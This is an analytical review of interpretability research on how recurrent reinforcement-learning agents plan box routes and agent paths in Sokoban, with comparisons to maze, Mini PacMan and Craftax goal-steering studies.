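The channel edits and the probe edits both rank box routes above the agent path. But the ratio between their scores falls from about 4:1 with the probe edits to 1.6:1 with the channel edits, almost entirely because the agent path scores higher.

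Even the smaller lead may be an artefact, because the researchers included pushing steps, where they say the agent channels have no causal role. If 30% of the steps were pushes, the agent channels controlled 76% of the walking steps. If 40% were pushes, they controlled 89%, slightly above the score for box channels. The agent path might then control walking about as reliably as box routes control pushing, and score lower overall only because it matters on fewer steps.

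The agent channels contain a copy of the push but have no effect during it, and there are two possible explanations. The network may keep overwriting the edited step with a fresh copy from the box route, in which case the edit would disappear within a tick or two. Alternatively, because the next-action channels also receive input directly from the box channels, the box route may bypass the agent path and leave the edit in place with no effect. In both cases, the box route would determine the agent's move during a push.

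Adding the agent channels to the box channels raised the score by only 1.8 points, which is within the error. This doesn't settle whether the agent path adds anything once the box route is fixed, because the errors suggest the tests didn't all use the same steps. If the errors are 95% margins on independent trials, the two tests that included box channels covered only about 1,000 to 1,100 steps each, compared with about 2,200 for the agent channels alone. The researchers may have edited box channels only when a suitable push was ahead. If many of those steps were pushes, editing the agent channels could have added little. The joint test would be more informative on steps where the box route allows two equally short walks.

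### Close to the output, last in the plan

The next-action channels have by far the highest scores. Disturbance alone can't explain these scores, since random moves would reach only about 58%. Almost nothing after these channels could reverse an edit.

The pooled channels determine very little of the plan. If an edit to them makes the agent in the row step up instead of right, and the square above is free, the box route on squares 3 and 4 stays the same. At the next move, the network can therefore extend a new path from the agent's new position back to square 2. An edit that made the box route point up at square 3 would have wider effects, because the agent would need to stand below the box instead of to its left. That would change the agent's walk to the box and then the push.

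A score based on one specified move doesn't capture this difference. A more useful score would count how many later moves change after one brief edit, compared with the same game without the edit. The next-action channels should then score much lower, since the network refills them from the path channels. Box routes should score higher, at least when the alternative route is good enough for the network to keep it.

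The agent channels are closer to the output than the box channels but score lower, so an edit's influence on the next move must also depend on whether the agent is using the edited plan layer at that moment.

### Were the probes only predictive?

Taufeeque and colleagues report that edits based on their channel labels are more effective than edits based on the earlier probes. This could mean the probes found directions that predict the plan without controlling it. The probe for the agent path fits this explanation well, because it could predict pushing moves from the box channels.

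But the probes are more than predictive. Edits with the box-route probe worked almost as well as edits to the box channels. Bush and colleagues also steered the Cambridge agent through whole puzzles with probe-based edits, so the directions their probes found must overlap substantially with what that network uses. *Interpreting learned search* itself describes some of the earlier probes as causal.

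A probe's direction mixes causal parts with merely correlated ones. The proportions vary by plan layer and by network, and they can't be determined from a good F1 score.

Another disadvantage of the FAR.AI probes was that they read both the cell state and the output, which look much alike, so a probe could put weight on either. But the network relies far more on the output. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to the output left the network unable to solve anything. Part of each probe edit may therefore have gone into the cell state, where it would have had little effect. This can't be the main reason for the agent path's low score, because the box-route probe read the same two sources and did well. The Cambridge edits changed only the cell state and still worked, so the two networks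 may differ in how much they rely on it.

The comparison between channels and probes isn't entirely fair, because the probe edit moves the activations only as far as its target score requires, while a channel edit can push a whole group of channels hard in the chosen direction. Some of the channels' advantage could come from the stronger edit.

One could test the explanation by keeping the agent-path probe's weights on the agent channels, setting all the others to zero and rescaling the edit to its original length. If success rose from about 21% towards 53%, the correlated channels would have been the problem. If it stayed low, the channel edits probably worked better mainly because they were stronger or balanced the agent channels better.

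The researchers initially labelled the channels according to how their activations predicted later moves. They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's action only through the path channels for imminent moves, partly because several of these path channels predict the next action almost perfectly. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out other connections. A test would be to change the unlabelled channels while holding these path channels fixed and see whether the agent's next move ever changes.

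## How the routes are built and which forms first

If the agent path copies its pushes from the box routes, the box routes should form first. The two FAR.AI channels that show this copying most clearly are in the same network layer, which takes its own output from the previous tick as input. A push should therefore appear on the agent's map one tick after it appears on the box map. None of the papers measures this delay, so the evidence for the order is indirect.

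### Evidence that box routes come first

Most mistakes in the Cambridge network's decoded plans were in the agent's walks between pushes, and fewer were in the box routes, which is consistent with the box routes forming first. Bush and colleagues add that later steps almost always corrected the mistakes, so unfinished plans probably account for many of them. But a walk often has several equally short versions, so the agent's path could contain more mistakes even if both plans formed together.

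Bush and colleagues got better evidence by showing the network boards with walls, boxes and targets but no agent, which never occur in training. On all five boards they present, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. The network can therefore build a box's route without the agent's position, whereas the agent's own route has to start from that position. On some of these boards the plan disappeared after many steps, which nobody has explained.

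The published examples show only the box routes. If the Cambridge network copies pushes as the FAR.AI network does, the agent path on these boards should contain the pushing moves but no walk from the agent to the first box. Running the agent-path probe on the same boards would test this.

Bush and colleagues also measured the F1 scores of both plan layers at each tick while holding the agent still for five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, at the start of 1,000 games. Both scores rose at every network layer, but the researchers do not report a lag between them, either over these ticks or over successive stages of training.

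Average F1 scores are not ideal for finding a lag, because the agent path ends with a lower score regardless of when it forms. A better test would record, for each push that eventually appears in both plans, the tick at which each probe first detects it. If the box routes form first, their probe should usually detect the push earlier.

The order can also reverse, with part of the agent path forming early and altering a planned push. In corridor puzzles like the Cutoff puzzles, the agent must not push the first box into the entrance. Bush and colleagues saw the decoded agent path grow backwards from the far box during thinking steps until it reached the entrance. The network then changed its plan for the first box and pushed it out of the way.

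Box routes probably form first in most puzzles, but in the FAR.AI network they depend to some extent on the agent's position. Taufeeque and colleagues found that moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, even when this doesn't lead to a better solution.

### How a route grows

The weights of the FAR.AI network show how it builds a route. The first marks come from the encoder, which consists of two convolutions with no nonlinear step between them. Taufeeque and colleagues could therefore multiply its weights together with those that lead into a gate of the ConvLSTM:

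*A* = *W*ₒₑ *W*₂ *W*₁,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the encoder's two convolutions and *W*ₒₑ connects the encoder to the output gate. The result is a single filter, 9×9 squares in size, that shows how the picture of the board directly affects each path channel.

In the channels for rightward pushes, for example, these filters mark a few squares to the right of a box and a few to the left of a target. The marks near the box begin a possible route, and those near the target end one. Some of the filters also start a route at the agent's square, which may be one way the agent's position influences the box routes.

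Other filters, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these segments. A box pushed right lands on the next square, where it could be pushed right again, so the forward filter copies the mark one square to the right. The backward filter copies it one square to the left, because the box could have been pushed from there.

Suppose a box on square 1 of an open row has to reach a target on square 10, which takes nine pushes, one from each of squares 1 to 9. If the encoder marks squares 1, 2, 8 and 9, five squares remain unmarked. Extending both segments by one square per round closes the gap in three rounds, while extending only the segment that starts at the box would take five.

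A route can also turn, because separate filters carry a mark from one direction's channel into another's, so that a push right can lead to a push down. These filters have smaller weights than the straight filters, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative activation at target and wall squares, which stops the filters from extending the route past the target or into a wall. Together, the extension and stopping filters encode part of what a push does in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as components of a transition model, which predicts the result of each action, even though the training was model-free.

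Routes in the Cambridge network seem to grow in the same way. On hand-built puzzles, Bush and colleagues saw decoded routes extend forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes two routes grew during the same tick. A convolution acts on every square at once, whereas conventional search programs usually extend one position at a time. The network also formed routes on boards with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on boards with four.

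These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often each pattern occurs. The weights are more general evidence because the same filters act on every board. Taufeeque and colleagues found forward and backward extension filters in all four additional networks they trained.

### How the network abandons a failed route

An extension filter passes on negative activation as well as positive, so when a route runs into a wall, the negative activation there can travel back along the route and erase it. A route that has grown backwards from a target loses its newest squares first, because the forward filter carries the negative activation towards the target.

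Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 board. The route grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn. Activation was stronger straight up, so the route continued that way, hit a wall, turned and then hit a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the junction and weakened the route there. The other branch then became active and grew until it joined the route coming from the box.

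To test this explanation, they replaced the negative activations near the second wall with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the failed branch and planned a route through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 512 puzzles, using moments when the activation of a planned move fell by more than half in one step after the activation at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbouring activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves. The researchers suggest that negative activations there also help to choose between rival moves and avoid deadlocks.

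The test probably overstates the effect of backtracking. Changing an activation from −0.8 to +0.8 removes a negative signal but also adds a positive one, which the extension filters can pass to the neighbouring square. This could keep the planned move active even if something else would otherwise have erased it. Setting the activation to zero would remove the negative signal without adding support for the route.

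In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall to the board across a route that the network had already planned, and each time the network formed a new route around the wall. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, but the network switched to the shorter route in only three. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

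The FAR.AI mechanism may explain the difference. A new wall creates negative activation that can erase the old route. A new gap leaves the old route intact, so the shorter route has to grow and displace it. However, nobody has traced this mechanism in the Cambridge network.

### Extending routes on larger boards

The FAR.AI network solved the 20×20 puzzle but failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. The activation faded as the route grew, and the network couldn't extend its plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. After Taufeeque and colleagues applied a constant multiplier to the weights that update the hidden state, the network solved the 40×40 version.

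The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to an appendix, 1.2 solved the puzzle, while at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The successful value was therefore probably 1.2. The same value also let the network solve zigzag puzzles up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before.

A simplified calculation shows why a small increase in the weights could help and a larger one could cause trouble. Suppose each square passes on 85% of its activation to the next. After 15 squares, about 9% is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 102%, so the signal hardly changes with distance. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so the signal grows until the gates limit it, and a wrong route may become too strong to erase.

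The experiment supports the idea that fading activation limits the length of a plan. It is weaker evidence about the extension filters, because the researchers scaled many other weights too. When they scaled only the filters of the path channels, the results were worse.

### What the network does with extra time

If a route grows by a limited distance per tick, longer routes should need more ticks. Bush and colleagues tested this with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half of the puzzles of each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps, respectively. Every four extra squares required about one more step, or three ticks. A plan that grows at a steady speed would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why a collection of rules of thumb would.

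Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the FAR.AI network six thinking steps at the start of a game increased its success rate on medium puzzles by 4.7%. Their 2025 paper gives the same figure for ten repetitions of the first observation. The benefit fell slightly with more than 16 steps. During the extra steps, the decoded box routes became longer and predicted the agent's later pushes more accurately.

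The extra thinking time seems to prevent hasty pushes. On puzzles that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The benefit was also larger for puzzles with longer optimal solutions. It didn't depend on how many positions A* had to examine, which suggests that the puzzles that are hard for the network differ from those that are hard for A*.

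### Pacing before the first push

The FAR.AI agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it extra time to plan even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium puzzles, most of which began within the first five steps of a game.

They then compared plans during cycles with plans at the same points in other games, using the hard puzzles.

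| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 score of box routes at the start (%) | 51.13 ± 1.52 | 68.13 ± 1.45 |
| Rise in F1 per step (percentage points) | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.15 |
| Growth of the plan per step (squares) | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The plans improved 60% faster during cycles, but they also started out worse. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score was 48.9 points short of perfect, compared with 31.9 points outside cycles. The average improvement per step was about 2% of the remaining gap in both cases. The faster improvement may therefore mean only that the agent paces when its plan is poor, and that poor plans improve quickly whatever the agent is doing.

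Interventions give better evidence that pacing provides useful time. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also replaced individual cycles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of the puzzles, the agent then made the same moves it had made after the cycle, for 30 steps or more, which suggests that the time mattered more than the movement in those puzzles.

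Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could stay put, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 per step. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stayed put instead of walking in cycles, while the total number of steps spent on the two combined remained roughly constant. This suggests that most cycles are a way of waiting, though a few may be accidents.

Halving the penalty for waiting may do little to increase waiting, because waiting also delays the reward for finishing. If the final bonus of 10 is twenty steps away, one step of delay reduces its present value by about 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.97. Halving the penalty therefore lowers the total loss from each step of waiting only from about 0.26 to 0.21.

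### When planning appears in training

Both networks learned to benefit from extra time early in training. The Cambridge network developed both its plan representations and its ability to improve plans during thinking steps early in the first 50 million transitions. Bush and colleagues found that versions of the network with more readable plans also had a larger increase in medium puzzles solved when given five thinking steps.

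This correlation fits the idea that the network uses these representations to plan, but many abilities improve at the same time early in training. To show that the plans cause the benefit, one would have to disrupt them during the thinking steps and check whether the extra solutions disappear.

In the FAR.AI network, most of the benefit of thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. The benefit grew slightly until 200 million, then levelled off on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network became better at deciding when to pace on medium puzzles, so it needed less forced thinking. The connections through which rival directions suppress each other had formed earlier, by 19 million steps. Neither group reports whether the connections for box routes appear before those for the agent path.

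### Whether the network searches

The groups agree that the network builds and revises routes but have disagreed about whether this is search. Bush and colleagues see a "strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search" and argue that the network evaluates its plans. In one of their examples, the first decoded route has the agent push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would block the agent's way to another box, and over the next few ticks the network replaces the route with a longer one. In another example, the network plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects the box that has an alternative target.

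Taufeeque and colleagues suggested in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had seen it revise its plans, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or represented a value for each, as their definition of search requires. They allowed that it might search in a way their tests had missed.

Later work by Taufeeque and colleagues on single channels answered part of this objection. They found that two routes for the same box were active at the same time, until the one with the stronger activation suppressed the other. They also compared the activations to a Q function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Targets increase the activation of moves that lead to them, obstacles reduce it, and the extension filters spread both effects along the route.

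The comparison is imperfect because the activations don't seem to include the penalty for each step. The agent usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. This is why it could pick the longer of two routes when the researchers had written most of that route into the starting state. The agent's value estimate for the whole game probably reflects route length, since it seems to count the planned squares, but the agent apparently doesn't use this count to choose between routes.

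Whether the network searches depends partly on what counts as a value. The activations qualify if a value is any quantity that ranks competing plans and decides between them, but the evidence is much weaker if a value must estimate the reward that a plan will bring. The known mechanism explains only some of the revisions that Bush and colleagues describe. Negative activation at walls can remove an impossible route, but nobody has shown how the network detects that a possible push would cut off another box, or that two boxes need the same target.

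Taufeeque and colleagues go further in their 2025 paper and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019, partly because they were concerned that such a goal could differ from the training goal. Here the training reward favours short solutions, while the network's own goal would be to connect boxes to targets by whichever workable route forms first, a difference that seems harmless.

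This proposed goal fits two results that are hard to explain by the training reward alone. One network chose the longer route, and another planned on boards without an agent, where no reward is possible. But the first result comes from a single puzzle, and the second comes from a different network than the one discussed here. The filters could also produce both results by simply extending marks from boxes and targets wherever these appear. The mesa-optimizer claim therefore depends on whether this process counts as reasoning towards a goal, which a description of the filters alone can't settle.

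## Goals and plans in other trained agents

Edits to one network, the FAR.AI DRC(3,3), showed that box routes steer the agent more than its own path does on ordinary puzzles. Both groups also trained other Sokoban agents and could read box routes from all of them. Only the Cambridge group edited both plan layers in its additional networks, and it used the shortcut puzzles, where agent-path edits had already done better in DRC(3,3). Neither group reports repeating the FAR.AI comparison on another network.

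Two of the additional agents are residual networks (ResNets), which are stacks of convolutional blocks that each add their output to their input. They have no memory, so they recompute everything at each move.

| Network | Group | Box routes | Agent path | Edits to both plan layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC(3,3), four more training runs | FAR.AI | channels found | channels found | not reported |
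| DRC(1,1) | FAR.AI | F1 of 72.3 | not reported | not reported |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | FAR.AI | F1 of 84.5 | not reported | not reported |
| DRC(1,9) | Cambridge | readable | readable | agent path ahead |
| DRC(9,1) | Cambridge | readable in network layers 6 to 8 | readable in network layers 8 and 9 | success varies by network layer |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Cambridge | best around block 10 | best around block 16 | agent path ahead in later blocks |

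### What the FAR.AI group repeated

DRC(1,1) has one network layer and runs it once per move. It solves 28.1% of medium puzzles, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-route probe on DRC(1,1) and got an F1 score of 72.3 on medium puzzles. The DRC(3,3) probe scored 86.4, but on hard puzzles. It isn't obvious which network had the harder test, because DRC(1,1) fails medium puzzles more often than DRC(3,3) fails hard ones.

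The probe predicted DRC(1,1)'s next few pushes well and distant ones less well, so this smaller network seems to plan less far ahead than DRC(3,3). Its plan still improved during thinking steps, and six such steps raised its success rate on medium puzzles to 33.9%. The extra puzzles it solved did not have longer solutions, whereas those DRC(3,3) solved did. DRC(1,1) also paces in circles early in the game. Thinking steps removed about 60% of these cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3), which may mean that a larger share of DRC(1,1)'s cycles are accidental.

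An agent-path probe on DRC(1,1) would be useful for testing whether the network copies pushes from the box map to the agent map through its recurrent filters, as DRC(3,3) does. If it does, the copy should appear a full move later instead of a tick later, which would make it much easier to see.

The nine-block ResNet has about 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3), and solves 59.4% of medium puzzles. A probe that read all its blocks together scored 84.5 for box routes and predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead, so a network doesn't need memory to represent a long plan. Probes of single blocks reached only 63.9, and Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that different blocks work out different parts of the route. The plan didn't improve from one move to the next, which is expected because the network starts afresh at each move.

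They describe the ResNet's plan as causal but report only predictions for it, not edits. In DRC(3,3), the next-box probe also predicted fairly well, but edits based on it hardly ever worked.

The four additional training runs of DRC(3,3) come closer to reproducing the internal mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels automatically using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where a given move will happen than on one where it won't. They kept channels that scored above 0.95. Each network had two to five such channels for distant moves and 26 to 31 for imminent ones. Most networks also had connections through which rival directions suppress each other.

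On the original network, these labels matched the hand-made ones for box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report editing the channels of the additional networks. They therefore repeated the finding that both plan layers exist, but not the measurement of how strongly each layer influences the agent's actions.

### Plans at different depths

Bush and colleagues varied the shape of the network but kept nine sequential stages of computation per move in all three agents, DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3). DRC(1,9) uses one set of weights nine times, and DRC(9,1) uses nine sets once each. These two agents trained on 100 million transitions, less than half as many as the Cambridge DRC(3,3).

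DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new unfiltered puzzles. Five thinking steps at the start of a game let it solve only 0.8% more medium puzzles, although they made its decoded plans more accurate. Linear probes could read both plan layers from single squares. On the shortcut puzzles, edits to the agent path were very successful. Edits to box routes were somewhat less successful but still clearly better than random vectors.

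This repeats the Cambridge order on a second network. It does little to explain why the order differs from FAR.AI's, because the puzzles and the rule for success hadn't changed.

DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of new unfiltered puzzles and improved by 5.3% on medium ones when given five thinking steps. Box routes were clearly readable only in network layers 6, 7 and 8, and the agent path only in network layers 8 and 9. In DRC(3,3), both had been readable in every network layer, so no difference in depth between them was visible.

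The edits followed a similar pattern. Edits to the agent path worked better in later network layers. Edits to box routes worked much better in network layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network represents the box routes in all three of these network layers but changes them only in layer 6, and that later layers compute which moves the agent must make.

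That would also explain a difference from DRC(3,3), where box-route edits worked best in the last layer. There, an edited route can return to the first layer at the next tick, before the agent moves. In DRC(9,1), it can't return until the next move, so an edit in a late layer may be less effective because the network has already derived the agent's step from the old route.

The 24-block ResNet shows the order of planning most clearly because it has no loops, so a later block is always a later stage of the computation. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million transitions and probed it after every block. The one-square probes for box routes improved until about block 10, and those for the agent path improved until about block 16. Both then got worse. The researchers suggest that the network first decides how to move the boxes and then works out what this requires of the agent.

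This is better evidence that box routes come first than the average scores over time in DRC(3,3). However, the Cambridge labels for a push are the same in both plan layers, so the agent-path probe could already read the pushes from the box routes by block 10. Its further improvement up to the peak at block 16 probably comes mostly from the walks between pushes, unless the network stores pushes for the agent in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. Scoring walks and pushes separately at each block would distinguish these two explanations.

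The decline after block 10 makes sense for a network without memory, which no longer needs the box routes once it has used them to choose a step.

Edits to both plan layers worked very well after the first block, although the probes were more accurate after later blocks. Bush and colleagues think that the network forms its initial plan in that block, which makes the plan easy to change. A slightly different explanation is that the edit works like extra information about the board. If the filters span 3×3 squares, as they do in the Cambridge DRC, each block's two convolutions carry information two squares further, so after one block no square can contain the result of a search across the whole board. Marking the short route as "never" at that stage may resemble drawing obstacles on it, which the other 23 blocks can then plan around.

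In later blocks, edits to the agent path succeeded more often than edits to box routes. So in this network the ranking by order and the ranking by influence can disagree, and the ranking by influence depends on the block edited. In an experiment that edited only a late block, the agent path would rank higher even if the network had calculated it from the box routes.

The ResNet also revises its plans. In one puzzle, the probe of the first block decoded routes that took two boxes to the same target. In later blocks, the network assigned that target to the box that couldn't reach any other and sent the second box further away. In two of the four puzzles Bush and colleagues show, the network had a successful plan by block 10.

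### A game without boxes

Mini PacMan has no boxes, so it can be used to test whether a DRC represents its own path when there are no box routes to derive that path from. The agent moves through a maze, eats the food on every open square and avoids ghosts that chase it. After it eats a power pill, the ghosts flee and it can eat them for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on randomly generated 13×13 mazes for 250 million transitions.

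The Sokoban label for the agent's path, which covers the whole rest of the game, barely worked in Mini PacMan. The agent there has to visit nearly every open square to finish the food, and the ghosts keep forcing it to change direction. The label would therefore often depend on the direction of a step that the network had no reason to plan yet.

Probes did better when Bush and colleagues limited the label to the next 16 moves. They tried one label that included directions and another that recorded only whether the agent would visit the square. A 3×3 patch was much better than a single square for predicting directions, but only slightly better for predicting visits alone.

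This result could mean that the network stores each direction across several neighbouring squares, or that it stores only the squares the agent will visit and the patch probe infers the direction from them. For example, if the agent is to the left of a row of three marked squares, the probe can predict that the agent will cross them from left to right. In Sokoban, by contrast, a probe could read the direction from a single square.

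The decoded paths often led to a pill, or to a ghost when the ghosts were edible. These paths changed more than the Sokoban plans did, and the agent seemed to consider several of them at once. Bush and colleagues conclude that their 16-move label is probably only correlated with what the network plans. Sixteen moves may go past the next pill or end before reaching it.

A natural second representation to look for would be the object the agent is heading toward. One could train a probe to predict the next pill or ghost the agent eats, then compare the effects of editing the target representation with those of editing the path representation. The published results include only probes of the path and no edits, so they don't show which representation affects the agent more, or even that the path representation affects it.

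### Two goals in a maze

An earlier study found an agent with more than one goal, as opposed to more than one layer of plans. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

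Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the agent had to choose at a fork between heading for the cheese and going another way. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A classifier that used three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after controlling for walking distance. This is odd for an agent that compares routes, since the straight line may go through walls. Mini and colleagues interpret the effect as a goal that becomes active when the cheese is visibly near.

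About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark the position of the cheese. Replacing their activations with those from another maze tested whether the agent uses them. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed the move in 11%. In some of the other 60%, the move may have stayed the same because both cheese positions lay along the same branch.

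Changing just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage often sent the agent towards a chosen part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each move on the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

so that long paths would not score lower just for being long. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The difference looks small, but it compounds. At those rates, the agent would be about four times as likely to follow a 20-step path without a mistake under the larger edit. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture.

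They found no matching set of channels for the corner. Instead, they steered towards it by adding a vector calculated from two versions of a maze with different top-right ends. They also made a vector for the cheese by subtracting the activations without cheese from the activations with it:

*a*′ = *a* + α(*a*_with − *a*_without).

When α is −1 and the agent is at its starting square, *a* is the same as *a*_with, so the edit gives exactly *a*_without and is equivalent to removing the cheese. The edit is more informative at later squares, because the vector still comes from the starting square. Subtracting the vector at those squares also made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

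On 100 mazes, each vector had an effect in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector weakened the pull of the cheese, but adding it did not strengthen it. Adding the corner vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. Applying the two effective edits together produced both changes.

The maze study by Mini and colleagues is the closest match outside Sokoban to a comparison of two representations, but it doesn't show which has more influence. Failing to strengthen a pull that is already strong provides little evidence of how influential it is. Which goal the agent pursues also depends on the maze, so there may be no fixed order. The two goals are related differently from the plans in Sokoban, where the agent path depends on the box routes for its pushes. The cheese and the corner are alternatives, and Mini and colleagues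 give no evidence that the network computes one from the other.

They also did not look for a representation of the route. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares, and the choice of destination determines every step. An edit to the route would therefore usually imply the same moves as an edit to the destination. Mazes with loops could be used to test whether the network represents its route separately.

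### An agent whose probes did not steer it

Edits based on probes failed completely in a later study of an agent with many possible goals. The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes experiments with a transformer of about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns a reward for each new achievement. The researchers trained it for a billion steps without a model of the game. They chose Craftax hoping it would encourage long-term reasoning that they could redirect to other goals, since Sokoban hardly allows such redirection.

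Researchers trained linear probes to predict which of several goals an agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes that read only the observation. What the agent sees and carries often makes it clear what it should do next. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe scores alone can't support this, because the baseline would score just as well if the agent represented a goal that was obvious from the observation. The comparison was much more useful in Sokoban, where the baseline performed poorly. The failed steering is better evidence, though the probes may have detected visible clues to a goal rather than the activations the agent uses to pursue it. A better test would use situations where two goals are equally sensible,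 so that the observation doesn't reveal which one the agent is pursuing.

The researchers had more success when they changed the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single task, such as killing cows, crafting torches or building bridges across water. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough for it to do the new task as well as the retrained copy.

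The extra training may have concentrated the new behaviour in these few weights, so they are not necessarily where the agent stores a goal. The researchers penalised the absolute size of changes to the weights, which favours a few changes over many. Another training method might have spread the behaviour more widely.

The researchers think they probably strengthened reflexes, such as a tendency to gather coal when it is nearby, rather than redirecting any long-term planning. They found weights tied to particular tasks but no general mechanism they could direct toward a goal of their choice. Since each set of weights came from training on a new reward, the transplants don't show which goals the original agent had or how strongly each one influenced it.
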